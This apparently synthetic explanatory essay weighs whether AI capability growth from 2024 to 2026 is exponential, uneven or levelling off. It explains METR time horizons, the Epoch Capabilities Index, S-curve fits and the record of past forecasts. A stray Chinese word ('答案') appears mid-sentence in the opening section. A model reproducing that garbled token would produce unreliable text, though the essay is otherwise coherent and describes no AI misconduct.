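# AI progress from 2024 to 2026: exponential, uneven or levelling off

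## The question and the measures it depends on

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are computer programs that learn from vast amounts of text to write text and code. Between 2024 and 2026 they improved quickly at mathematics, programming and problems that take many steps of reasoning. Most observers agree that the models improved, but they disagree about whether progress is exponential, uneven or levelling off. The答案 matters because many forecasts of how AI will affect jobs, science and safety extend past trends into the future. In 2026 several AI executives also claimed that a singularity had begun. The term is contested, but one common meaning is runaway machine self-improvement, and the claim depends on a view of how AI is progressing.

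Two terms come up throughout the dispute. A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. The training is largely reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. A checkable task is one whose result a computer can verify quickly, such as code that comes with tests or a formal mathematical proof.

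On the exponential reading, AI capability grows by a constant percentage per unit of time, or by a percentage that itself keeps rising. The best-known evidence is a chart by METR, a research non-profit, showing the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an exponential fits the results for models up to March 2025 much better than a straight line does, and METR has seen no sign of slowing. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still found fast improvement, but also growing difficulty in measuring it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the stronger claim in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), arguing that progress has itself sped up and that AI's contribution to AI research explains much of the change.

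On the bounded reading, the recent climb is the steep part of an S-shaped curve. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted such a curve to METR's data and placed its steepest point in the past. They suggest that ordinary language models had already begun to level off when reasoning models arrived and started a second burst of growth, which may also level off unless another breakthrough follows. They claim that the data support a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth, which they also consider plausible, and they do not offer their account as a forecast.

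On the uneven reading, no single curve describes AI progress. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) calls the help its researchers get from AI agents (systems that use tools to carry out tasks on their own) "jagged". It estimates that the agents succeed on 79% of tasks that involve monitoring a training run, but on only 25% of those that involve writing code for serving models to users. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, argues that benchmark curves badly overstate what AI can do in the messier conditions of real research. METR's results also lend this view some support. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that in METR's November update models kept improving exponentially on some tasks but remained weaker where the work called for judgement.

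### Growth curves

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period:

y = a + bt

Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in every period:

y = a·e^(kt)

Here k is the growth rate, and the doubling time, ln 2/k, is constant. On a logarithmic scale, where each equal step up the axis multiplies the value by the same factor, the curve becomes a straight line with slope k.

Hyperbolic growth is faster still:

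y = a/(T − t)

In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes half as long as the one before it, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date, T. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, compared eight candidate curves in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) and called the hyperbola the "singularity" model. Growth is faster than exponential whenever the doubling time keeps shrinking, even if the curve never reaches infinity.

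Logistic growth has a ceiling, L:

y = L/(1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

The date m is the inflection point, at which y stands at half the ceiling and after which the absolute gain per year shrinks. Differentiating the formula gives dy/dt = ky(1 − y/L), and dividing by y gives the growth rate:

growth rate = k(1 − y/L)

When y is tiny next to L, the bracket is almost 1 and the curve is practically exponential. At 10% of the ceiling, the growth rate is still 0.9k. A doubling time that began at 4 months would have lengthened to only about 4.4 months, which is very hard to see in noisy data. Yet the curve would have less than three and a half doublings left before the ceiling, and at its original pace it would cover them in little more than a year.

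METR gives a related reason for not fitting logistic curves to its data. The early part of a logistic curve looks like an exponential, so when only that part has been observed, small differences in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling. This is a fair reason to distrust any particular estimate, but a much weaker reason to think there is no ceiling.

The table shows how far the curves diverge from the same starting point. In every row, the quantity is 12 today and is currently growing at a rate that would double it every four months if that rate held.

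| Curve | Today | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 12 | 37 | 62 |
| Exponential | 12 | 96 | 768 |
| Hyperbolic | 12 | infinite before the sixth month ends | – |
| Logistic, ceiling 120 | 12 | 63 | 110 |
| Logistic, ceiling 24 | 12 | 24 | 24 |

Telling which of these rows applies requires either a record long enough to show whether the growth rate has been changing, or knowledge of what drives the growth. Today's value and speed alone are not enough.

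### The time horizon

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes with a stated probability. A task's length is the working time a skilled human needs to complete it. To estimate this, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, times them on the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts at each one. The suite that METR used through the first half of 2026 holds 228 tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no usable human timings for 29% of them and used an expert's estimate instead. The AI model then attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.

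The next step turns those passes and fails into a curve. METR assumes that the chance of success falls smoothly as tasks get longer, and METR (2026), in a March note on its modelling assumptions, writes the relation as

P = σ(β(ln h50 − ln t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

In this formula, t is the time the task takes a human, and METR fits h50 and β separately for each model. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. It has the same S-shape as logistic growth, but here it describes how success depends on task length, not how AI progresses over the years.

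When t equals h50, the bracket is zero and P is one half, so h50 is the 50% horizon. For the 80% horizon, set P to 0.8. The odds of success are then 4 to 1, which requires β(ln h50 − ln h80) = ln 4, and so

h80 = h50·exp(−ln 4/β)

The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With β = 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and a smaller β widens the gap.

Take, for example, Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. METR first estimated its time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% reliability and 27 minutes for 80%, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The ratio of 289 minutes to 27 is about 10.7, so β = ln 4/ln 10.7, or roughly 0.58. With that value, the formula gives the model a 71% chance on a one-hour task and a 43% chance on an eight-hour task. The success rate falls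 slowly as tasks get longer, and on the same fit, a model with a headline horizon of "nearly five hours" fails about one in five half-hour tasks. At 99% reliability, the formula gives a horizon of about seven seconds. That figure should not be taken literally, and METR does not report 99% horizons, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

The ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons depends only on β. As long as β stays roughly the same across models, both horizons double at about the same pace, and METR finds very similar trends for both.

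The hours in a time horizon are the time people need for a task, and they serve as a gauge of its difficulty. Readers often take them for the length of time that an AI can work unattended, which is the first misreading listed in a January note by one of the metric's main authors (METR, 2026). An AI agent that succeeds usually finishes several times faster than a person. The human times are also for people new to the task, like a new hire or a contractor, so somebody who already knows the code might need far less time. A 50% horizon doesn't mean that the AI has an even chance on every task of that length. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

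After estimating each model's horizon, METR plots the logarithm of the horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line, which amounts to fitting an exponential to the horizon itself. Nguyen and Fithian, Berkeley statisticians who criticize parts of the method, stress that the release dates play no role in estimating the horizons. The exponential trend is therefore an empirical finding, not an assumption built into the measure.

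### The Epoch Capabilities Index

METR's tasks come mostly from software work. Epoch AI built a broader measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from many existing benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with an agreed way of scoring them. Epoch AI estimates that a single benchmark is useful for one to three years before it saturates, meaning that the best models all score so near the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates them.

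The shape of a percentage score makes this unavoidable. A score cannot pass 100%, so a model that keeps getting better by equal steps must produce smaller and smaller gains as it nears the top. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the ECI, describe the relation with the same S-shaped function that METR uses:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α measures how sharply the benchmark separates weaker from stronger models. When C equals D, the score is 50%. The slope of the curve at any score P is αP(1 − P), so a small gain in capability adds about a third as much to the score at 90% as at 50%, and about a twenty-fifth as much at 99%. Faulty questions can make scores level off even earlier. A flattening benchmark score is therefore not, by itself, evidence that AI progress is flattening. The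 sudden rise that often comes before it is equally poor evidence that progress sped up, because the curve is as flat near 0% as it is near 100%.

Designers can widen the useful range of a benchmark of a given size only by making it less precise at each level of capability. According to *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a thousand questions of equal difficulty measure capability precisely over a narrow range. A thousand questions of widely varying difficulty cover a wide range, but the results are noisy because there are few questions at each level.

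Epoch AI addresses the problem with item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, another online critique of the horizon data, illustrates the method with 200 students sitting a 50-question mathematics exam. The percentage of correct answers is a poor guide to ability because it depends on which questions the examiner set. The method instead estimates each student's ability, and each question's difficulty and sharpness (how well it separates stronger students from weaker ones), by finding the values that best reproduce all the right and wrong answers.

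In the ECI, AI models take the place of students and whole benchmarks take the place of questions. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. That is enough because the benchmarks have models in common. If some models have taken both an easy test and a hard one, their results determine how much harder the second test is, and models that took only one of the two can then be placed on the same scale. For example, in Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 mini at a medium setting scored 78% on a mock version of the AIME, an American school mathematics contest, and 19% on FrontierMath, a set of much harder problems. Both scores are consistent with a single ECI of about 142.

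The scale has no natural zero or unit, because the formula fits equally well if every capability and difficulty shifts by the same amount. Epoch AI therefore fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The index has no maximum. A score of 142 is meaningful only in comparison with other scores. A ten-point gap should represent the same improvement anywhere on the scale, so a change in the yearly gain means that progress has sped up or slowed down.

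All of this assumes that one number can stand for a model's ability, which conflicts with the uneven reading. Ho and colleagues concede that the assumption is strictly false but defend it as a useful simplification. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, their single number accounts for about 81% of the variation. Some of the prediction errors follow a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark.

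### Exponential in what unit?

The horizon and the index describe largely the same succession of models. Naam reports a rule of thumb that each doubling of the 80% horizon corresponds to about 5 ECI points among the models METR has tested. A steady gain of 15 points a year would therefore mean a doubling every four months. The recent pace is close to that. Epoch AI puts it at 14 points a year and OpenAI, on its internal version of the index, at 16.4, according to a Russian trade-press report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Those rates convert to doubling times of about 4.3 and 3.7 months.

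Steady progress of this kind looks different on each measure. The table shows an imaginary series of models that gains 5 points every four months. The last column gives their scores on an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 150.

| Month | ECI | 80% horizon | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 140 | 1 hour | 12% |
| 4 | 145 | 2 hours | 27% |
| 8 | 150 | 4 hours | 50% |
| 12 | 155 | 8 hours | 73% |
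| 16 | 160 | 16 hours | 88% |
| 20 | 165 | 32 hours | 95% |

The index rises in a straight line, the horizon grows exponentially, and the benchmark score follows an S-curve and flattens. "Linear", "exponential" and "levelling off" each correctly describe one column. The same difference appears in real data. Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability had risen by a constant 0.55 of their original units a year, which by their own conversion means a horizon that multiplies by 7.6 every year.

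Two analysts can also seem to contradict each other when they describe the same trend on different scales. Epoch AI takes the logarithm of METR's horizons before it looks for acceleration, so it calls a trend linear when METR would call it exponential. When Epoch AI reports an acceleration in that measure, it means growth faster than exponential.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *How to game the METR plot* found it a little circular to assume that the logarithm of task length is the natural scale of competence and then to announce that competence rises steadily on that scale. The objection has some force, because the step from 3 minutes to 30 may not be as hard for an AI as the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian estimate that the shorter step is much easier. But a logarithmic axis does not guarantee a straight line, since the points could have curved upwards or downwards.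 Human time also has a practical meaning that index points lack, because an employer can put a price on a day of work.

Converting between these two units preserves the direction of any change in pace. If 5 points always go with a doubling, the ECI line bends upwards when the doubling time shrinks and downwards when it lengthens. A ceiling on horizons would therefore slow the index's growth. If horizons followed a logistic curve whose early growth was worth 15 points a year, the index would still gain 13.5 points a year with the horizon at a tenth of its ceiling, and 7.5 points a year at the inflection point. This test is only as good as the rule of thumb, which is based on models whose horizons METR could measure, and METR describes its measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with that suite of tasks.

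## The case for exponential or faster growth

People who see exponential or faster growth argue mainly from the record. Several measures of AI capability have followed steady or steepening trends for years, and most people who forecast a slowdown have been wrong. Even if the trend broke in 2028, AI would by then be far more capable than it is now, because a quantity that doubles every four months grows eightfold in one year and 64-fold in two.

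### METR's series from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra

METR puts the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 3.5 minutes and that of GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 214 minutes. The horizon of o1, released between them, was about 40 minutes, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, has a horizon of about one human working week. The table counts that week as 40 hours. Its last column shows the doubling time implied by the increase from the model in the row above.

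| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | about 40 minutes | 6 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 3.3 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 3.4 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about 40 hours | 4 months |

Over three and a half years, the horizon grew almost 700-fold.

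The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is very uncertain. METR can only narrow down a model's ability if its suite contains enough tasks that the model fails, and by February few were left. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, counts 19 software tasks in the suite that would take a person more than eight hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the model's horizon. The lower figure implies a doubling time of ten and a half months since GPT-5, and the upper one about six weeks. Lee quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In April, Lee thought nobody could yet tell whether the apparent acceleration of the preceding months was real or a statistical artifact.

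The estimated growth rate also depends on the choice of tasks. In January 2026 METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. When METR (2026) re-estimated recent models on the new suite, GPT-5's horizon rose from 137 minutes to 214, but that of Claude Opus 4.5 rose only from 289 to 320. The implied doubling time between the same two models therefore went from 3.3 months to 6.2. METR later also corrected a modelling error that had raised recent estimates by up to 20%, so the rows of the table are not perfectly comparable. A few months of data provide very little evidence about the growth rate, so the case for exponential growth rests on the whole series.

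METR (2026) acknowledged in a February progress report that even the enlarged suite was nearly saturated and that testing stronger models would require longer tasks. Kinniment and colleagues added longer tasks in METR's update of 20 November. According to Newsroom America, some of the new tasks would take people far longer than anything in the original suite, and others are more open-ended. Faisal writes that The Information reported that the exponential trend had held, with the horizon doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

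The new hard tasks matter more than one further point on the chart, because a suite with too few of them could hide a plateau as easily as an acceleration. They also allow a test of the trends that METR published in January, eight months before Astra came out. METR's long-run trend, a doubling every 196 days, would have taken the horizon from GPT-5's 214 minutes to about 14 hours by Astra's release. A doubling every 131 days, the trend for models since 2023, would have taken it to 28 hours, and a doubling every 89 days, the trend since 2024, to 76 hours. Astra's horizon of a working week falls between the two faster projections and is nearly three times the slowest. The test is rough, since METR changed its tasks in between. Human times for very long tasks are also often estimates, because few people can be paid to spend weeks on a task while being timed.

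### Has the doubling time shortened?

The published doubling times cover different periods, and much of the confusion about whether progress has sped up comes from comparing them without noting which period each one covers.

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Models covered |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 3.6-fold | 2019 to 2025 |
| 131 days | 6.9-fold | 2023 to 2025 |
| 89 days | 17-fold | 2024 to 2025 |
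| about 4 months | 8-fold | METR's chart before the November update |
| about 3.6 months | 10-fold | METR's chart after the November update |

The rows in days all come from METR's January release. The later the starting year, the shorter the doubling time, as one would expect if growth had sped up. METR had not re-run GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the release's new tasks, so it joined their old estimates to the new ones for later models. The joined series doubled every 196 days, the same as before, but METR notes that it followed a straight line on the logarithmic chart slightly less well. The poorer fit is a second hint that growth sped up, because a series that bends upwards would fit a straight line less well.

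The figures since then do not show the doubling time shrinking further. A doubling every 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is slower than the 89 days METR reported in January. The difference may well be noise, and the suites differ. But faster-than-exponential growth requires a doubling time that keeps falling, and METR's numbers fit a simpler explanation at least as well, which is that the pace rose once, sometime in 2024, and has stayed roughly the same since. The implied doubling times in the first table follow the same pattern, dropping after o1 and then staying between 3.3 and 4 months. Growth at a steady pace like this would still be exponential, and much faster than before 2024.

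Small differences in the doubling time lead to large differences in the forecast. Starting from 40 hours, two more years of growth with a 196-day doubling time would bring the horizon to about 530 hours, or three months of human work. With a 131-day doubling time it would reach about 1,900 hours, close to a working year, and with an 89-day doubling time nearly 12,000 hours, or about six years. People who agree that growth is exponential can therefore disagree by years about when the horizon will reach a given length. Zvi Mowshowitz, who regards superintelligence in 2027 as a real possibility but not the most likely outcome, gives this sensitivity as a reason for caution in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

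Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about language models, objects to the 50% threshold itself. He wrote *Misplaced panic over AI progress* after METR put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos at about 16 hours. In it, he argues that a chart of tasks on which a model fails half the time gives no information about reliability, which he considers the technology's main weakness. He also notes that models which had nearly exhausted METR's tasks at the 50% threshold still had plenty of room to improve at 80%.

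The 80% series gives his objection some support for 2025. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a LessWrong thread, lists an 80% horizon of 20 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, and 25 minutes for GPT-5. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November, was 27 minutes, about the same as for older models, as The Decoder noted. From o3 to Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon more than tripled, while the 80% horizon rose by only about a third. At that pace, the 80% horizon would double every 17 months. METR finds similar trends at both thresholds over its longer series, so this may have been a noisy half-year.

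### The Epoch Capabilities Index

On Epoch AI's index, a second record of progress, GPT-4 scored 125.8, o1 142.3, GPT-5 150 and GPT-6 Astra 167. The frontier gained 9 to 10 points a year from GPT-4 to o1, 11 to 12 from o1 to GPT-5, and almost 16 from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. By November, two newer models had taken the top places (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

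A constant gain on this index corresponds to exponential growth in time horizons, so rising gains look like faster-than-exponential growth. However, the average gain depends heavily on the starting date, because the whole period includes a slow stretch followed by a jump. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, scored 130, only about 4 points above the 15-month-old GPT-4. Six months later, o1 added another 12 points.

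Since the jump, the pace has been steadier. Epoch AI's rate of 14 points a year covers the period since late 2024, while OpenAI's in-house rate of 16.4 starts in August 2025. Most of the gap seems to come from the starting date rather than from a flattering in-house version, because Epoch AI's own scores for GPT-5 and Astra give nearly the same rate as OpenAI's over nearly the same months. The gap is also too small to be strong evidence of a recent acceleration. If Astra had scored two points lower, the rate since GPT-5 would also have been 14.

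The index also makes METR's more dramatic results look less exceptional. Marcus, citing a graph by Ramez Naam, says that Claude Mythos was not far off the index's existing trend. He means this as a reason not to panic, and it is evidence against a sudden acceleration in the spring of 2026. But it doesn't weaken the claim of steady growth, because the model roughly continued a rising trend.

### Why growth might become faster than exponential

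The record since 2024 is better evidence for fast exponential growth than for growth whose rate itself rises. People who expect the rate to rise rely partly on arguments about what will happen next, including one from Cotra that depends only on the nature of long tasks.

Cotra observes that short tasks are hard to share out. Nobody could divide an hour of debugging among several programmers, because each step depends on what was learned in the earlier ones. An eight-hour task, such as writing a simple browser game, is a little easier to split, though the parts keep interfering with each other. A month-long project often goes faster when people divide it up. Nearly every project that takes years consists of smaller jobs, so very few tasks take a year in the way that fixing one bug takes an hour. She suspects that most big software projects are collections of jobs that take a few weeks each.

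If that is right, AI agents may not need to work up to year-long tasks one doubling at a time. Once they can consistently complete tasks of, say, 80 hours, some agents could act as managers, dividing a project into pieces of that size and assigning them to others. The group could then make progress on a project of any length, and its time horizon would climb quickly from weeks to practically unlimited, much like the hyperbola in the previous section.

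Cotra thinks this probably won't work completely. Team members benefit from understanding the whole project in ways that a list of tickets can't capture, and dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs that understanding might take two months. She does expect it to work for a surprisingly large class of software, because agents are cheap and can handle far more documentation and record-keeping than people will tolerate. She notes that by March 2026 agents had already written a web browser and a compiler for the C programming language, jobs that would take a person weeks or months, though they did so imperfectly and only from very precise specifications.

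This argument requires agents to succeed consistently. If a project has ten parts that must all work, an agent that succeeds half the time on each part would finish the project about once in a thousand attempts, while one that succeeds 99% of the time would finish it nine times in ten. The 50% horizon is therefore the wrong measure of how close agents are to succeeding consistently. Automatic tests help a great deal, because an agent can retry a part until it passes, but relying on them limits the argument mainly to work that a computer can check.

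A horizon that shot up this way would also be hard to interpret, because the agents might be no better at any single piece of work than a month earlier. In that case, human working time would have stopped being a good measure of difficulty. One of Cotra's colleagues has already proposed replacing it for very long tasks with the calendar time a large team would need.

The other argument for steepening growth is that AI can speed up its own development. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated in a study inside Anthropic that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and attributed most of the speedup to the use of AI, though Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. If faster research produces AI that is better at research, the doubling time should start to fall again.

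### The record of past forecasts

Forecasts of a slowdown have a poor record over these years. In November 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested that just making models larger no longer brought proportional gains. The Information and Bloomberg published similar reports about Google and Anthropic. TIME's *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible* describes a wave of articles announcing that AI had hit a wall. On 20 December OpenAI presented o3, which scored about 72% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems on which the best score a year earlier had been 4.4%.

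Sutskever may still have been right about what he said. The gains of o3 came largely from reinforcement learning, not from scaling up the earlier training method, so they don't contradict a claim about size alone. The mistake was to treat the limits of one method as the limits of the field. Predictions of a plateau fail in large part because they require judging methods that companies have not yet tried, as well as the one they are using.

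*AI Has Been Surprising for Years* (Karnofsky, 2025) notes that until about 2015 anyone could name simple things that people did easily and computers did badly, such as recognising an object in a photograph or writing down speech. Those examples no longer hold, and many newer claims about what AI could not do proved false soon after people made them. By October 2025, an international AI safety report that governments had commissioned as an annual publication needed more frequent updates, according to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from more than 100 fields, had risen from about 5% to about 25% in roughly nine months. They judged further improvement more likely than a plateau, and AI did keep improving over the next year.

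People who expected rapid progress have sometimes guessed too low as well. On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The leading model at the time had a horizon of about five hours. Extending the trend since 2019 gave somewhat less than 20 hours, but she set her median at 24 because growth might have sped up, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. Claude Opus 4.6 came out three weeks later with a horizon of about 12 hours, half her median. In March she called the forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December, if anyone could still measure it.

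The November update provides a provisional check on both of Cotra's forecasts. The 40-hour horizon in September was well above her January median and exactly at her 80th percentile, so she had considered a result that high unlikely but possible. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach about 85 hours by the end of the year, more than three times her first forecast and slightly below her second. Her January forecast was too low mainly because it relied on a trend that began in 2019, although models had been improving much faster since 2024.

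Others also expected slower progress. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and practised forecasters, says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert has substantially underestimated progress. Zvi reports that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

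The most famous forecast of very fast progress overestimated it, at least at first. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research and surpassing humans within a few years. One of its curves for the time horizon rises faster than exponentially. In August 2025, commenters in tdo's thread compared that curve with the results for GPT-5. The curve put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of the year, while GPT-5's was 25 minutes. One commenter doubted that any model would close an eightfold gap in the remaining months, and none did. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 27 minutes, about a ninth of what the curve required. Another commenter pointed out that the scenario predicted a top score of 85% on a coding benchmark by the end of August, when the actual figure was about 75%.

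Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors have graded events as moving more slowly than their scenario. But by November 2026 Kokotajlo, the lead author, was saying that an intelligence explosion would come in 2027 after all, Mother Jones reports in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). He was reacting to a different kind of evidence. Zvi reads the speed-up that METR found at Anthropic as several months ahead of the scenario's timetable for AI research. But Naam finds in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of tasks AI completes in actual research at OpenAI was falling further behind the scenario between June and October. Both claims can be true, since many short pieces of help from AI can speed up a company's research even if its agents don't manage long projects alone.

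Exponential forecasts of measured time horizons have so far been more accurate than forecasts of a plateau or faster-than-exponential growth, provided that forecasters estimated the growth rate from models released since 2023 or 2024. Most of this evidence covers less than three years, and nearly all of it concerns tasks that a computer can score.

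## The case for a bounded growth curve

Nobody thinks that AI capability can grow forever. People who favour a bounded curve also claim that the ceiling is close enough to matter. Some say the data already show growth slowing, and others point out that exponential trends always end.

In February 2026, Ge and colleagues made the most detailed case that the data curve away from exponential growth. ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted a revised version as a position paper, a format for arguing a point of view. The revised title is "Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially", while the original title was a question. In the revised abstract, they also call for better ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

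### One S-curve through METR's data

The first fit needs two numbers for each AI model: its release date, d, and METR's estimate of its 50% horizon, h. Ge and colleagues looked for the logistic curve that comes closest to the horizons, which means choosing the ceiling L, the rate k and the inflection date m to minimise the average of

(h − L/(1 + e^(−k(d − m))))²

Anyone can fit a bounded growth curve to METR's published estimates using a spreadsheet with a solver. METR's original study reported that such curves put the inflection point far in the future, but Ge and colleagues, using newer data, found that it had already passed.

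The fitted curve depends heavily on how errors are measured. METR minimises squared errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so an error of a factor of two counts the same for every model. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in the horizon itself. Suppose a curve is 30 minutes too high both for a model with a 5-minute horizon and for one with a 137-minute horizon. Their fit weights the two errors equally. METR's weights the first almost a hundred times as heavily, because the curve is too high by a factor of seven for the weaker model and by only 22% for the stronger one. A fit in plain minutes therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models and provides little information about the years when horizons were a few seconds or minutes.

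Progress did seem to slow across those last few models in 2025. On METR's old task suite, according to the values tdo lists, o3 reached 1 hour 32 minutes in April, Grok 4 reached 1 hour 50 in July, GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 in August, and OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max reached 2 hours 42 in November. The frontier gained about 12 minutes a month between o3 and GPT-5, then about 7 minutes a month between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Growth also slowed in percentage terms, since the last step implies a doubling time of about 14 months.

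METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, 152 minutes longer than that of GPT-5, released three and a half months earlier. With that estimate included, the monthly gains were growing, so a curve fitted in minutes rather than on a log scale would not be expected to level off. The paper's finding that the inflection point had passed therefore suggests that its data stop just before Opus 4.5, although METR added the model to its chart on 19 December, weeks before the paper came out.

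### Splitting capability into base and reasoning

In the second model, which is meant to explain the shape of the curve, Ge and colleagues treat an AI system's capability as the product of two parts. Base capability comes from ordinary training on text, and reasoning capability comes from the further training that reasoning models receive. Each part improves at its own pace.

Fitting the model requires a link function, which converts an underlying score that can take any value into a capability. A sigmoid link gives each part a ceiling, while an exponential link lets it grow without limit. Ge and colleagues tried three link functions and compared the average squared gap between predicted and measured horizons. The sigmoid had by far the smallest error, and they concluded that, within their model, sigmoid growth is more plausible than exponential. Because few AI models were available, they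 also used priors, which are assumptions built into the fit, to keep successive parameters from varying erratically and fitting noise.

With the sigmoid link, base capability passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024, ten weeks after the release of o1-preview. Reasoning capability was projected to pass its inflection point on 6 June 2026.

The consequences follow from a little algebra. When two quantities multiply, their growth rates add. If both parts follow logistic curves, with b for base and r for reasoning, then

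growth rate = k_b(1 − b/L_b) + k_r(1 − r/L_r)

Both brackets shrink as the parts approach their ceilings, so the total can only fall. By late November 2024 the base term had dropped to half its original size. The paper has a theorem for the general case, in which any number of components multiply and each follows the same S-curve a fixed interval after the one before. At first the product grows exponentially, at the components' combined rate. Each component stops contributing to the growth rate as it nears its ceiling, and once the last has passed its inflection point, the product stays above a quarter of its maximum.

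A product of logistic curves can look exponential for a long time and still be bounded, but it cannot speed up unless a new component starts. Growth did speed up in 2024, and both Epoch AI and Ge and colleagues link the change to reasoning models. Ge and colleagues leave it to experts in the field to judge whether another breakthrough of the same size will follow.

This makes the model hard to refute. If horizons keep growing after the forecast plateau, a defender can say that a third component has started. To be testable, the model would need a rule, fixed in advance, for distinguishing a new component from a further improvement in reasoning. Companies have kept changing how they train reasoning models, so the distinction isn't obvious.

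The comparison with METR's exponential is also weak. Ge and colleagues' two-part model comes closer to the measured horizons, but it has more parameters, and extra parameters nearly always improve the fit to the data used for fitting. They call the comparison "not rigorous" for that reason. They also tested each curve on the data used to fit it, and scored the curves by squared error in the horizon, whereas METR's method minimises error in the horizon's logarithm. A fairer test would have fitted both curves without the latest models and compared how well they predicted those models' horizons, and new releases have since made such a test possible.

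### What the curves implied for late 2026

The single S-curve passes its inflection point, at half the ceiling, before the data end. The longest horizon in the data is about 2.7 hours, so the ceiling can be at most about 5.4 hours. If the inflection point fell between the releases of o3 and GPT-5, the ceiling would be between 3.1 and 4.6 hours. The curve therefore implies that horizons in late 2026 would be at most a little over five hours.

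The two-part model gave a less pessimistic projection, which roughly matched METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levelled off. Its figure for September must therefore be below the about 14 hours that METR's long-run trend implied.

Faisal reports a horizon of about 40 hours, or a working week, for GPT-6 Astra in September. That is more than seven times the highest ceiling of the single S-curve and nearly three times the upper limit of the two-part model. METR's change of task suite raised GPT-5's horizon by a factor of 1.56. Raising the single curve's highest ceiling by the same factor to allow for this gives 8.4 hours, still only about a fifth of Astra's figure.

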